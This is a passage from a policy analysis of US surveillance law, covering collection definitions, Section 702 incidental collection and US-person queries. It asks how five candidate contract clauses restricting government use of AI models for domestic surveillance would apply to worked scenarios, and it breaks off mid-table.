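Clapper also used "collect" more narrowly than the written rules did. Phone records are lists of numbers, dates and call lengths, which are intelligible when they arrive, so they met the 1982 regulation's test for when electronic data is collected. Neither that regulation nor USSID 18 required anyone to open and read the records first, though a lawyer could have argued that most were not collected because no employee had received them for use. Clapper later apologised for his answer and called it erroneous, so his definition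 of the word may not fully explain why he gave it.

An official could give a developer the same kind of assurance today. The official might sincerely say, "We do not collect Americans' calls," and the statement could be true in a technical sense even if the agency's computers had already stored and transcribed those calls.

### Why the starting point matters

Agencies have practical reasons to want information to count as collected only at some point after they capture it. Internet messages from many people travel over the same cables, broken into small pieces, and it's often hard to tell whether a piece is relevant before capturing it. Astral Codex Ten, which is critical of the agencies, accepts that this technical constraint is real but adds that members of both parties and inspectors general have repeatedly found that it enabled abuses.

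Radio raises the same difficulty. Under the 2011 text of USSID 18, NSA staff who come across certain international radio channels with one end in the United States may process the traffic without a scan list, to find out whether the channel carries anything worth collecting. They have two hours, unless a senior official approves more. If every signal counted as collected on arrival, staff would have to apply rules about US persons to traffic they couldn't yet read and might discard the same day. They might have to examine more of it to work out whose it was.

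Critics reply that the harm begins when an agency copies a private call, and that the copying is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment even if no one listens. A defender of the agencies could answer that the callers still have everything they had before, and that a copy erased within seconds takes very little from them.

The argument from storage doesn't depend on settling that point. Once an agency has an archive, it can look back at the private lives of people nobody was interested in at the time of the calls. They are then protected only by the agency's rules about who may search the archive and when. Lee and colleagues point out that the 1982 definition also let the government gather encrypted data without triggering the safeguards of Executive Order 12333, including limits on how long it could store the data.

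The Defense Department accepted part of this criticism when it changed its definition. The Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2016) explains that counting information as collected on receipt makes all the manual's protections apply immediately and improves accountability. But the department also gave its agencies more time to decide what to keep. Under the old rules they had 90 days from collection, though the total could be longer because they could hold data before it counted as collected. Under the new rules they have up to five years for information about US persons that they gathered intentionally. If they gathered it incidentally while pursuing someone else, the limit can be 25 years if the target was believed to be abroad. The signals annex has its own retention rules for the NSA.

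The 1982 regulation also used "retention" only for keeping information about US persons that staff could retrieve by a name or other identifying detail. Under that definition, an agency could store thousands of Americans' conversations on unlabelled tapes without "retaining" any of them.

### When a model reads everything

These definitions were written when understanding a conversation usually took a person. A language model can do much of that work as soon as the data arrives, and how the definitions apply depends on the task.

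Under the 1982 regulation, a recording that a person could play and understand was arguably intelligible even before it was transcribed. Translation raises the question of who has to understand the recording. A call in Pashto is intelligible to its speakers and to some analysts, but not to most of the agency's staff.

Indexing has a clearer effect. Once a model has labelled the tapes in the warehouse with the speakers' names, staff can retrieve them by name, so the agency is retaining information about those people in the 1982 sense. This is true even though nobody has listened to the tapes and the agency has no new recordings.

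Flagging, in which a model marks calls that seem important, does not fit USSID 18's definition of selection well. The visible part of the 2011 definition describes someone inserting a term such as a phone number into a scan list. A model told to flag "anyone who sounds angry about the war" needs no phone number or fixed list of words. It separates interesting messages from the rest, which is the purpose of selection, but a lawyer could argue that no selection has taken place. The 2016 manual avoids this problem because it counts the calls as collected when the agency receives them.

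Those who think machine reading should count for less argue that it does little to the person whose messages are read. A spam filter processes every email in an inbox, and few people feel that it has spied on them. Software doesn't gossip about what it reads or recognise a neighbour, as a human analyst might. If an agency's model discards a call and no person ever learns what was in it, the callers may be better off than if an analyst had listened and made the same decision.

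The opposing view is that the scarcity of human attention used to be an important safeguard. Astral Codex Ten argues that cost was the strongest deterrent to examining everyone's messages. An agency could search automatically for a dissident's name, but people could avoid detection by not writing it. A model can work out from context whom a message is about, and could go through a whole database to give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

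The spam filter comparison fails once the model's output can affect someone. An analyst who reads a one-line summary of a call has learned something about it without opening the recording. If a score automatically sends a traveller to extra screening, the traveller is affected even though no one has read the messages used to compute it. Both cases would be missed by a rule that counts information as collected only when a person examines the original communication. Counting all machine processing as collection would cover them, but it would also cover virus scanners and backup software. The rule would therefore need to distinguish programs that handle messages from programs that produce information about the people in them.

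Whether machine reading counts also affects when an agency must delete a call. USSID 18 requires the NSA to destroy, "upon recognition" and with some exceptions, calls solely between US persons that it picked up by mistake. If a model identifies such a call, the agency has an awkward choice about whether that counts as recognition. If it doesn't count, the agency could keep the call until a person opened it. If it does, the call would be deleted sooner, but the agency would find it hard to argue that the same model's reading of other calls didn't count.

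### The unopened feed

Suppose an agency lawfully intercepts a foreign phone link under Executive Order 12333, and thousands of the calls are to or from people in the United States. A model transcribes every call and builds an index of speakers, phone numbers and subjects, but no analyst has opened any of it. The agency has collected the calls by the 2016 manual's definition, but it may not have by the 2011 text of USSID 18 if it processed the whole feed without selecting anything.

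| Candidate wording | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful-use standard | Permits | The agency intercepted the calls lawfully, provided it also follows the rules for handling them |
| Law-anchored ban | Cannot tell | "Surveillance" and "intentionally" each have two plausible readings |
| Listed-practices ban | Forbids, unless the contract makes an exception | Indexing people's calls by speaker is a form of monitoring |
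| Function-based ban | Forbids | The index links thousands of people in the country to what they said |
| Authorisation-based ban | Forbids | No court order names the callers |

The wording of the law-anchored ban would not settle a dispute between the agency and the developer. The agency would argue that any surveillance ended with the interception, and that it was aiming at foreigners anyway. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, anticipated the second argument when it criticised OpenAI's contract, noting that the government has for years described its mass surveillance of Americans as incidental, and so not intentional. The developer could reply that the agency deliberately had the model transcribe and index every call, including those with an American number at one end. If the model was connected to the live link, the developer could add that the model was part of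 the equipment that acquired the calls.

The listed-practices ban is firmer on this point. Anthropic's full policy applies to both live and stored data, so the agency would gain nothing by arguing that it hadn't collected the calls yet. It would do better to cite a foreign intelligence exception in its contract.

Under the function-based ban, the result depends on whether the model builds the index. If the model only produced transcripts, the ban might permit the work, because speech can be transcribed without finding or linking anything about the speakers. An agency could then use a different program to build the index.

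The authorisation-based ban has the same problem that the agencies face at intake, because the model can't determine whether a call involves an identifiable person in the United States until it has processed at least some of the call. Read strictly, the ban stops the model from processing any of the feed, even to find Americans' calls so that the agency can delete them. An exception could allow a brief automated check if the model could only delete a call, seal it or pass it on as foreign. The NSA's 2023 policy sets a comparable limit on data that the agency takes in temporarily without search terms while setting up targeted collection. Staff may use the data only for that initial technical phase and must then delete it.

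## Are people surveilled when their messages are gathered incidentally?

A nurse in Ohio, who is a US citizen, emails a cousin in Istanbul. If the NSA has chosen the cousin as a Section 702 target, it also receives the nurse's emails to the cousin. The agencies call this incidental collection. They did not target the nurse and need no court order naming the nurse, but they may keep the emails under the minimisation rules.

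OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon forbids "intentionally" using its models for domestic surveillance of US persons. Whether that ban protects the nurse could depend on what an agency intends when it collects the emails, or when it later gives them to a model.

### How an American's messages get in

The NSA usually starts with the cousin's email address. In "downstream" collection, the government makes a provider such as Google hand over the target's messages, as Fortune (2023) explains. In "upstream" collection, telecoms companies help the NSA pick out the target's messages as they cross the internet's main cables. PCLOB points out that the government gets only the messages an American exchanged with the target, so it doesn't get the nurse's emails to a sister in Texas.

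Americans can also appear in the data without having written to a target. The oversight board's 2014 report, in a passage quoted by the blog barnoldlaw (2014), gives the example of two foreigners discussing a US person. The government may keep and use that conversation too, under the same rules.

Three other terms are easy to confuse with incidental collection:

| Term | Example | Position under Section 702 |
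|---|---|---|
| Incidental collection | The cousin, a target, exchanges emails with the nurse | Lawful; agencies may keep the emails under the minimisation rules |
| Inadvertent collection | The NSA tasks an account that it believes is the cousin's, but it is the nurse's | An error; agencies must generally destroy what they gathered |
| Reverse targeting | An agency suspects the nurse, and tasks the cousin's account to get the nurse's emails | Forbidden |
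| "Abouts" collection | The nurse emails the sister and mentions the cousin's email address | Stopped in 2017 and banned outright in 2024 |

Even people who write about surveillance law mix these terms up. The Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining America's Ability to Collect Foreign Intelligence*, which defends the programme, uses "inadvertent collection" to mean incidental collection. The mistake would matter in a contract, because a promise to delete all "inadvertently collected" messages would cover messages the NSA collected by mistake but not the nurse's emails.

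The ban on reverse targeting depends on the government's purpose. That purpose is hard for outsiders to check, because an agency interested in an American can hide that interest by targeting a foreign contact who has real intelligence value. Under the statute, the ban applies only when the agency already has a specific person in mind, so it doesn't stop an agency from targeting a terrorist group's members partly to identify unknown Americans who are in touch with the group.

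"Abouts" collection could reach much further into domestic communications. EPIC, a privacy group, explained in comments to the oversight board that the NSA could acquire a wholly domestic message between two Americans if it mentioned a target's email address. The NSA suspended the practice in 2017. Congress prohibited it in 2018 but let the government restart it after notifying Congress, or in an emergency, and removed those options in 2024. EPIC also claimed in its comments that the NSA had restarted the practice, but the government told the board in July 2025 that it had not done so since 2017.

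### What the public figures leave out

Almost none of the estimated 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025 should be Americans. PCLOB puts the FBI's compliance with its targeting procedures at 99.96% or better from June 2021 to November 2024, compared with 99.82% for the NSA. It concludes that the agencies very rarely target US persons, even by mistake.

That conclusion seems fair, but the compliance rate reflects only errors, such as late paperwork, delays in dropping a target and collecting too much. Gathering the nurse's emails doesn't count as an error.

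ODNI's annual report gives numbers for targets, search terms and unmasked names, but there is no official count of the Americans whose messages the programme takes in. Campaigners have asked for a figure for years. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center complained that the NSA refused to provide "even an estimate" (Common Dreams, 2015). Fortune noted in 2023 that the agencies weren't keeping data on this.

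Intelligence officials have given two main reasons for not counting how many Americans' messages they collect. An email address doesn't reveal its owner's nationality, so staff would have to research people they have no interest in, which would itself invade those people's privacy. The work would also take analysts away from their jobs. Both are good reasons not to attempt a complete count, but weaker reasons not to make an estimate. An agency could study a small random sample, or use phone codes and internet addresses to count messages with one end in the United States without opening them. The estimate would be imprecise, since some Americans live abroad and many foreigners live in the United States, but it would show whether the number was closer to thousands or millions.

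The following illustrative calculation starts from the 349,823 targets in 2025 and treats each as one correspondent. All the other inputs are invented, so the result is not an estimate.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets who exchange messages with any Americans | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| American contacts for each of those targets | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Americans swept in, after removing 20% as duplicates | 28,000 | 350,000 | 2.8 million |

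The high result is a hundred times the low one, and no published figure rules out either. The number of messages would be larger still. If each American in the middle column exchanged 30 messages a year with a target, the agencies would collect about 10 million messages. Outside groups also lacked the data, so they hedged their estimates. When James Comey led the FBI, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, wrote that the government "potentially" collected tens of millions of Americans' communications. The Brennan Center's *Reducing "Incidental" Collection Under FISA Section 702* (2017) put the number at possibly millions a year.

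These figures also leave out collection under other authorities. The Defense Department rewrote its intelligence manual in 2016. Robyn Greene of New America's Open Technology Institute told Defense One (2016) that the new rules allowed "really widescale incidental collection" of Americans' information, even if only for a limited time.

### Is foreseeable collection still incidental?

Supporters of the programme don't claim that the agencies collect Americans' messages by accident. At a hearing of the oversight board, a questioner told Robert Litt, then ODNI's top lawyer, that the word "incidental" frustrated people because this collection was unavoidable. Litt agreed that it was "not accidental" and "not inadvertent", according to a transcript on the blog emptywheel. He called it incidental because it came with collecting the target's communications.

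On this view, the choice of target makes the collection lawful. Police who have a warrant to tap a suspect's phone don't need a second one to listen when the suspect calls a dentist. An article from the think tank FPRI (2017) argues that if the government lawfully targets a foreigner abroad, collecting Americans' messages with that person is incidental "no matter how predictable or on what scale".

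PCLOB reports that all three federal appeals courts to consider the question, the Second, Ninth and Tenth Circuits, held that incidental collection under Section 702 needs no warrant and is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. PCLOB's staff add that incidental collection is "different in scope and kind" from targeting an American. An agency that targets the cousin gets the nurse's correspondence with the cousin, but not the nurse's messages to everyone else. For this reason the board unanimously concluded in 2014 that the programme would be a poor tool for monitoring political activists.

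Supporters also argue that these messages are among the most useful the programme collects. CNAS (2017), another think tank, gives the example of Mohamed Mohamud, who lived in Oregon and exchanged emails with a foreign target. The contact led the FBI to investigate him, and a jury later convicted him of trying to bomb a Christmas tree lighting in Portland. The collection can also protect the American whose messages are gathered. PCLOB describes a case in which the FBI discovered that a hostile country's intelligence officers were seeking information about weapons of mass destruction from a US person who didn't know who they were.

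Critics think this argument undermines the word "incidental", because it is misleading to call Americans' messages a by-product if the government knows it will get them and values them. EFF's *Decoding 702* says the agencies target foreigners in ways that "inherently and intentionally" sweep in Americans' communications. The ACLU argues that the NSA often knows and intends that it will capture them. Emptywheel accuses Litt of redefining "incidental" so that the government can wiretap Americans on purpose while denying that it does.

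They also answer the comparison with a phone tap: a judge must find probable cause before police can tap the suspect's phone and hear the dentist, but no judge has reviewed the evidence on the cousin, who doesn't have to be suspected of anything. The Brennan Center argues that because targets don't have to be suspects, the Americans they communicate with are more likely to be ordinary people too. It proposes limiting targets to foreigners who might reasonably have information about threats to US security. That would reduce incidental collection without requiring analysts to work out which correspondents are American, but the agencies would lose some information about foreign governments and economies that is unrelated to any threat.

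The oversight board, PCLOB, has supported parts of both arguments. In 2014 it found the programme legal and reasonable, according to PBS, and reported "no evidence of intentional abuse" in its own summary. But it also wrote, in a passage quoted in Daily Kos' *The Privacy and Civil Liberties Board's Fail on NSA Surveillance*, that the "unknown and potentially large scope" of incidental collection was one of the features that pushed the programme close to the limit of what the Constitution allows.

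The 2023 report went further. A majority of the board wrote that the collection of Americans' messages "should not be understood as occurring infrequently" or as inconsequential, according to Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023). The majority worried that prosecutors could use material gathered for intelligence. The vote was 3-2, and CyberScoop reports that the two dissenters accused the majority of not focusing on "the actual risks at hand". All five members still wanted Congress to renew the law.

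One of those dissenters, Beth Williams, was the board's only remaining member when its staff published the 2026 report. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called it "a BethCLOB report" in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board's having only one member is a good reason to give the report's judgments less weight than a full board's, but it doesn't affect the appeals court rulings the report cites.

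The two sides mostly agree on what happens to the nurse's emails but disagree about whether the government should need a separate justification for collecting the nurse's half of the correspondence. The appeals courts have held that collecting it doesn't require a warrant, but that doesn't settle whether the government needs one to search the stored emails for the nurse's name later. The courts were interpreting the Fourth Amendment, and a developer can write a stricter rule into a contract. The nurse would probably still say that the government had been reading their mail after learning that it was only interested in the cousin.

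### What "intentionally" and "deliberate" do

FISA uses the word "intentionally" in its limits on Section 702. The government may not intentionally target anyone it knows to be in the United States, use a foreigner as a pretext for targeting someone there, or target a US person abroad. It also may not intentionally acquire a message if it knows at the time that the sender and all the recipients are in the country. None of these limits covers a message between an American and a foreign target. The ban on "abouts" collection is similar, because the Attorney General's guidelines forbid the government to "intentionally acquire" such messages.

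Like OpenAI's clause, the law-anchored ban applies "consistent with" FISA, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that "intentionally" means the same thing in the contract as in the statute. On that reading, the nurse's emails fall outside the ban because the government was targeting the cousin. Laperruque (2026) warned in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that "intentionally" and "deliberate" could "dramatically undercut" the clause for this reason. He gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were Americans, the military got the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberate" tracking.

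A respectable counterargument draws on American tort law, under which people generally intend a result if they want it or know it is substantially certain to follow from what they do. Someone who throws a brick into a packed crowd can't avoid liability by saying they were aiming at the ground. By that standard, an agency intends to process Americans' emails if it knows that the collection it is processing includes thousands of them.

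The broader meaning would forbid most large-scale foreign intelligence work, because almost any large set of foreign messages includes some from Americans. A court might doubt that the Pentagon agreed to that in a contract that also allows "all lawful purposes". It seems more likely to adopt the narrower meaning, especially since the contract names FISA.

However, even the narrower meaning doesn't excuse everything an agency later does with the emails. OpenAI's clause covers how the Pentagon uses the model, which is a separate act from intercepting the messages and can have a separate purpose. Suppose the NSA collected the nurse's emails only because it wanted the cousin's. If an analyst then asks a model what the nurse thinks about the war, the analyst is deliberately seeking information about an American, even though the emails were collected incidentally. The agency would need a different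 defence, such as that searching stored messages isn't surveillance.

The wording of a request can therefore be better evidence of intent than how the data was gathered. An analyst who asks for a translation of "the emails from US addresses" is choosing messages by where the writer seems to be, which shows an interest in Americans that "translate these emails" does not. Many requests will fall between the two, such as "list everyone who wrote to the target more than twice".

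The word "deliberate" in the second sentence of OpenAI's clause doesn't help much. That sentence confirms that the ban covers deliberate tracking, surveillance and monitoring, which lets the Pentagon argue that anything less than deliberate is allowed. A developer could drop both words, but then an agency would break the contract whenever a model unexpectedly came across an American's message. "Knowingly" would be a better compromise, because it would excuse an agency that didn't expect to find such a message, but not one that knew thousands of them were there.

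### Translating the email of 1,000 targets

Suppose an agency holds a year of email from 1,000 foreign targets, all lawfully chosen under Section 702. It asks a model to translate everything into English. The agency knows that the targets exchanged much of this email with Americans, but it hasn't asked for anything about those Americans.

| Candidate wording | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful-use standard | Permits | The collection was lawful, and agencies may translate it if they follow the minimisation rules |
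| Law-anchored ban | Probably permits | The agency is aiming at foreigners, so the surveillance of Americans is not "intentional" in FISA's sense |
| Listed-practices ban | Forbids, unless the contract makes an exception | Reading the targets' email is monitoring people without their consent |
| Function-based ban | Permits translation alone | The model does not find, link or infer anything about the Americans |
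| Authorisation-based ban | Forbids for emails with identifiable Americans | No court order names them |

The answer is clearest under the lawful-use standard. Congress planned for this kind of work in 2024. It limited the unminimised Section 702 data that the FBI could put into its analytic systems, but made an exception for cases where the FBI has agreed to give another agency technical, analytical or linguistic help.

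The answer is probably the same under the law-anchored ban, though the developer could argue that the agency knew what was in the emails. Under OpenAI's actual contract, the problem might not arise at first, because OpenAI says the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services. But if that agreement copied the March clause, the NSA could use the model to translate all of the Americans' emails.

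The listed-practices ban protects everyone, so it forbids translating the 1,000 foreigners' email even if none of them has ever written to an American. An intelligence agency would not accept that, so it would negotiate an exception for foreign intelligence. Unless the exception treated Americans' emails separately, it would let the model translate those too, and the broadest of the five bans would no longer protect the nurse.

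The function-based ban would apply if the agency asked for more than a translation. If the model also listed the Americans in the emails, or summarised what each one said, it would be finding and linking information about many identifiable people in the country. The weakness of this rule is that translation isn't harmless. Only a Turkish speaker could have read the nurse's original emails, but once they are translated, any analyst with access to the data can read them or find them by searching for an English word.

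The authorisation-based ban protects the nurse best, but it would also hinder the agency most. The model would have to leave out any email if it could identify an American at one end. These emails include communications between terrorists abroad and people in the United States, which the Second Circuit called "of particular importance". If Mohamud's emails had been in a language that the FBI's analysts couldn't read, the model could not have translated them without a court order naming Mohamud. The FBI might have needed the translated emails as evidence to get that order.

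## Is searching stored messages for an American a new act of surveillance?

Suppose the cousin in Istanbul is relevant to an FBI investigation, so the FBI holds a copy of the nurse's emails. Months later, an agent types the nurse's name into the bureau's search system and reads what comes up. Officials call this a US-person query, a search of stored Section 702 data with a term likely to identify a specific US person. Critics call it a backdoor search, because the agent can read an American's emails without the court order a wiretap would need.

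### What the search adds

The government argues that the search gives it nothing it didn't already have. As PCLOB explains, a query only helps an analyst focus on some of the messages the agencies have lawfully collected. Detectives likewise don't need a warrant to reread an old case file with a new suspect in mind. A search can also protect privacy, because an agent who can't search for the nurse might have to read all of the cousin's mail, including many other people's messages, to find out whether the nurse is in it.

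Critics reply that the law let the government collect the nurse's emails only because it was interested in the cousin. When an agent searches for the nurse, the interest has shifted to an American, and nobody has had to give a judge any reason to suspect the nurse. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) says the agencies routinely run these searches "for the express purpose of finding Americans' phone calls, text messages, and emails". EFF adds that the agencies lobbied for Section 702 as a tool for use abroad, but that the FBI now uses it in routine law enforcement.

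Both descriptions of the search are accurate. The FBI collects no new messages, but by choosing to search for the nurse, it learns something about the nurse that nobody there knew. The search clearly violates a developer's ban on finding things out about people, but falls outside a ban that covers only collecting data.

### The Hasbajrami case

The courts have come closest to answering the constitutional question in *United States v. Hasbajrami*. The defendant is a lawful permanent resident, and so a US person. The authorities arrested him in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence.

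Hasbajrami was already in prison when the government revealed that some of its evidence came from earlier, warrantless collection under Section 702, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). The trial court let him withdraw his guilty plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He then pleaded guilty again, on the condition that he could appeal.

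In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, found that the government had not needed a warrant to collect his emails with foreigners. But it treated searching them as a separate event that had to be reasonable in itself. It relied partly on *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully seize a phone during an arrest still need a warrant to search it. The judges also wrote that if the government stores enough messages for later use, the programme begins to look "more like a dragnet" and a query "more like a general warrant", the kind of open-ended permission to search that the Fourth Amendment was meant to end.

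The Second Circuit gave some weight to the filing-cabinet comparison. It thought an FBI search of the bureau's own files was arguably like traditional police work, but that a search of much larger databases, which other agencies had built for foreign intelligence, raised different concerns. The court did not decide whether either kind of search needs a warrant. It called such questions "difficult and sensitive", as Lawfare reports, and sent the case back to the trial court because there was too little evidence about what the FBI had searched.

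The trial court's ruling in *U.S. v. Hasbajrami* (2025) became public in January 2025. Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York ruled that the government presumptively needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for a US person. She reasoned that the government could otherwise build up a store of Americans' messages and search them whenever it liked.

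The government argued that a foreign intelligence exception to the warrant requirement applied. To use it, the government had to show that the searches served more than ordinary law enforcement and that getting a warrant would have hindered them. Hall accepted the first point but not the second, because the FBI had run the searches over many months and had not explained why it couldn't have gone to a judge. She added that the searches were unreasonable even if the exception applied.

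Hasbajrami won this argument, but Hall still declined to exclude the evidence, because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in 2011, long before they could have known that they needed a warrant.

The ruling is the first of its kind, and other judges disagree with it. The FISA court held in 2024 that these searches don't require a warrant, and another court found in an unpublished opinion that a query "is not a separate search". Some commentators who favour requiring a warrant think Hall left the government an easy way to avoid getting one. She accepted that the searches served national security, so next time the government may only have to explain why the search was urgent.

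The Second Circuit heard a new appeal on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), which says that FBI agents searched for Hasbajrami dozens of times. The ACLU and EFF (2025) had filed a brief urging the judges to uphold Hall's ruling. The court does not appear to have decided the case by early December.

A decision for Hasbajrami might not end warrantless searches. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FISA court could go on approving them, while trial courts within the Second Circuit could exclude the resulting evidence. Exclusion would matter much more to an FBI agent who hopes to bring a prosecution in New York than to an NSA analyst whose work will probably never reach a courtroom.

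### The FBI's record

Until the summer of 2021, the FBI's search system included Section 702 data unless an agent opted out. Many agents searched it without meaning to, but some of the searches that caused the most concern involved politics.

The FBI has admitted to improperly searching for people involved in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and people arrested in the racial justice protests of 2020, according to Nextgov. EPIC (2023) quotes the oversight board's finding that improper searches related to civil unrest "numbered in the tens of thousands" over about a year. In an April 2022 opinion, the FISA court described an analyst's search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms were linked closely enough to foreign influence. Roll Call reports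 that the FBI also improperly searched for the last names of a US senator and a state politician.

The FBI began tightening its rules in 2021, and Congress wrote many of the changes into law in April 2024. Agents now must opt in to search Section 702 data. Before they search for a US person, they must write down their reasons and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer, except in an emergency. The FBI and the Justice Department each review the search afterwards.

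PCLOB's 2026 report gives the following figures:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-person search terms, FBI | 119,383 | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| US-person search terms, NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 4,684 | 3,775 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| Sensitive queries, FBI | Not available | Not available | 227 | 839 |

The FBI's number of US-person queries fell by 94% between 2022 and 2025, although it rose by about a third in 2025. In the first year after the 2024 reforms, 98.66% of these queries complied with all the rules, so about one in 75 broke at least one. Some of those failures were procedural, since 99.3% of the queries met the main requirement, which is to be properly aimed at foreign intelligence.

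Sensitive queries, by contrast, nearly quadrupled in a year. These use terms related to political, media and religious organisations, or to prominent people in them. The FBI told PCLOB that it had not formally studied the reason for the rise, but it suggested "significant operational need" and said that agents had become more familiar with the rules. A wider definition wasn't the cause, because the FBI had stopped counting searches connected to universities, which made up seven of the 227 sensitive queries in 2024. PCLOB says few sensitive queries broke the rules, which is some reassurance but doesn't explain why the FBI ran so many more of them.

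Searches made only to find evidence of a crime also increased. Congress banned most of these in 2024, with exceptions for threats to life and for material that prosecutors must preserve or hand over in a court case. The FBI ran 114 such searches in 2024 and 1,081 that used US-person terms in 2025, though the second figure may include duplicates. The Justice Department has found no improper ones since the ban, and the FBI says it had more material to produce for court cases in 2025.

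### Why the counts are disputed

The FBI counts distinct search terms, so an agent who looks up the same person every week adds only one to the yearly total. The other three agencies include approved terms that may never have been used. The NSA's figures also leave out searches of metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. So adding the first two rows of the table wouldn't give a meaningful total.

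The figures can make the intrusion look larger than it was. A "US person" can be a company, and a search term can refer to infrastructure such as a power station. In the first half of 2021 the FBI recorded 3,171,012 US-person queries, but almost all came from a few large batches that one employee ran to look for possible victims of Russian hackers. Batches also inflate the error rate. If an agent searches for fifty phone numbers at once and two fail the test, the FBI counts all fifty as improper.

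They can also miss searches. In February 2025 the Justice Department decided that an FBI filter, which agents used to pick out one participant's messages from earlier results, had been running queries that nobody recorded. PCLOB considers the privacy risk small, because the results nearly always came from messages that the agent's first search had already found. But nobody can now work out how often agents used the filter. *Senators* (VPNLab.io, 2026) reports that the FISA court objected to similar tools in March 2026, in an opinion that the government has kept secret. EPIC sued on 24 November for its release.

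The compliance rate depends on how the FBI labels its searches. The Justice Department audits every search that the FBI labels a US-person query, but if an agent wrongly marks an American as a foreigner, reviewers will catch the mistake only if that search is sampled. Earlier rates came from visits to a few dozen field offices, so they don't compare well with the current one. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer seemed to be making improper searches on a wide scale, but according to VPNLab.io, the same review could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past".

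Even with these gaps, the fall in the FBI's searches is probably real. It is far too large to be an artifact of counting, and the FBI counted searches the same way throughout. The filter had been available since 2014, so it could explain the fall only if agents came to rely on it as ordinary searches got harder to run. No published evidence shows that they did, but that is hard to rule out without records.

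### Should a judge approve each search?

The oversight board has given several answers over time. In 2014 it asked the NSA and CIA to search stored messages for a US person only after writing down facts showing that the search was likely to find foreign intelligence. Two of its five members, David Medine and Patricia Wald, already wanted the FISA court to approve the search terms.

By 2023, a three-member majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) held that view. *PCLOB's Split on FISA Section 702, Explained* (Marquis, 2023) reports that the majority wanted a court to approve each search term for a US person before the government could see the results. Travis LeBlanc, one of the three, argued that this would reduce errors and build public trust, according to the news site The Record. Biden administration officials opposed the idea, warning that it could slow urgent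 terrorism and espionage investigations (Associated Press, *A key U.S. government surveillance tool should face new limits*, 2023).

The board's chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, told The Record that the majority had tried to keep the burden small. An agent would need a judge's approval only if the search found something, as 1.58% of US-person queries did in 2022. At that rate, the FBI's 119,383 terms that year would have produced about 1,900 requests to the court. The 7,413 terms in 2025 would have produced about 120, although agents who search more selectively may find something more often. The argument that judges would get too many requests to handle was much stronger in 2022 than it is now.

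The two dissenters, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, called the proposal "contrary to the evidence and unmoored from the law", according to CyberScoop. They also thought it might backfire. IAPP's *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks* quotes their warning that it would force "potentially invasive and unnecessary investigation of U.S. persons". If the FBI got a vague tip about the nurse, a quick search might show that the nurse and the cousin write only about family. If the agent first had to persuade a judge, the agent might pull the nurse's phone records or question people at the hospital to get enough evidence. ODNI also says that agencies often run these searches at the start of an inquiry, before they have probable cause.

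Franklin was not convinced that the searches were that valuable. In a separate statement quoted by the Brennan Center, she contrasted the government's "difficulty in providing examples" of their value with its ability to show the value of Section 702 as a whole. The FBI's best examples involved Americans who were potential victims of foreign hackers or spies. In those cases, she argued, the government could likely establish probable cause or rely on an exception, such as the victim's consent.

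PCLOB's staff have since described a case that is harder for her side to answer. In 2023 the FBI stopped a potentially imminent attack by a US person who had picked out infrastructure sites inside the country. It had first identified the suspect and searched Section 702 data for them less than a month earlier. The results helped the FBI follow the plot as the suspect changed messaging services. The public account doesn't include what the FBI knew before the first search, so we can't tell whether a judge would have approved that search or whether an emergency exception would have applied.

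Court approval has already been tried on a small scale, and it went badly. From 2018, the FBI needed a FISA court order to read the results of certain searches in criminal cases unrelated to national security. By September 2023 it had never applied for one, even though the government reported a handful of cases in which it should have. Agents may have seldom needed such searches, or they may not have recognised when the rule applied. Either way, the requirement did little until someone checked the searches themselves.

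The 2026 staff report raises a different concern, that agents may now be searching too little. The Justice Department suggested three reasons: paperwork, "audit fatigue", and fear of punishment for honest mistakes. It also had anecdotal evidence that some agents were reading through Section 702 data by hand instead of running a query. If so, the reforms may sometimes have exposed more people's messages to an agent. But neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has studied the causes systematically, and the inspector general's witnesses relied mainly on conversations and impressions. Searching too little could plausibly lead the FBI to miss a threat, but the evidence doesn't show that it has.

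The report carries less authority than the earlier two. The board had a quorum when it approved the project in December 2024, but only one member by the time the staff finished. The figures are still useful because most come from other bodies, including ODNI and the inspector general. The staff covered only what had changed since 2023, so their report does not reverse the board's call for court approval.

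### Everything a journalist wrote to foreign contacts

Suppose an FBI analyst asks a model to search the Section 702 data that the FBI lawfully holds for everything an American journalist has written to foreign contacts, and to summarise what it finds. The journalist isn't suspected of a crime, but several of the contacts are officials in a government the United States is watching.

Under the FBI's rules, the Deputy Director must approve a search for a member of the media, except in an emergency. The search must also meet the usual conditions for a query. A request for "everything" on a journalist would be hard to justify under the rule against retrieving unnecessary material, since the journalist's messages may include family news and conversations with confidential sources.

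A model makes such a request more tempting. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models erode the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. If a search for the journalist returned 4,000 emails, an analyst without a model would need days to read them all and would probably skip most. A model can read them all in minutes and list the journalist's sources, though the Deputy Director approved the same search term in both cases.

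| Candidate wording | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
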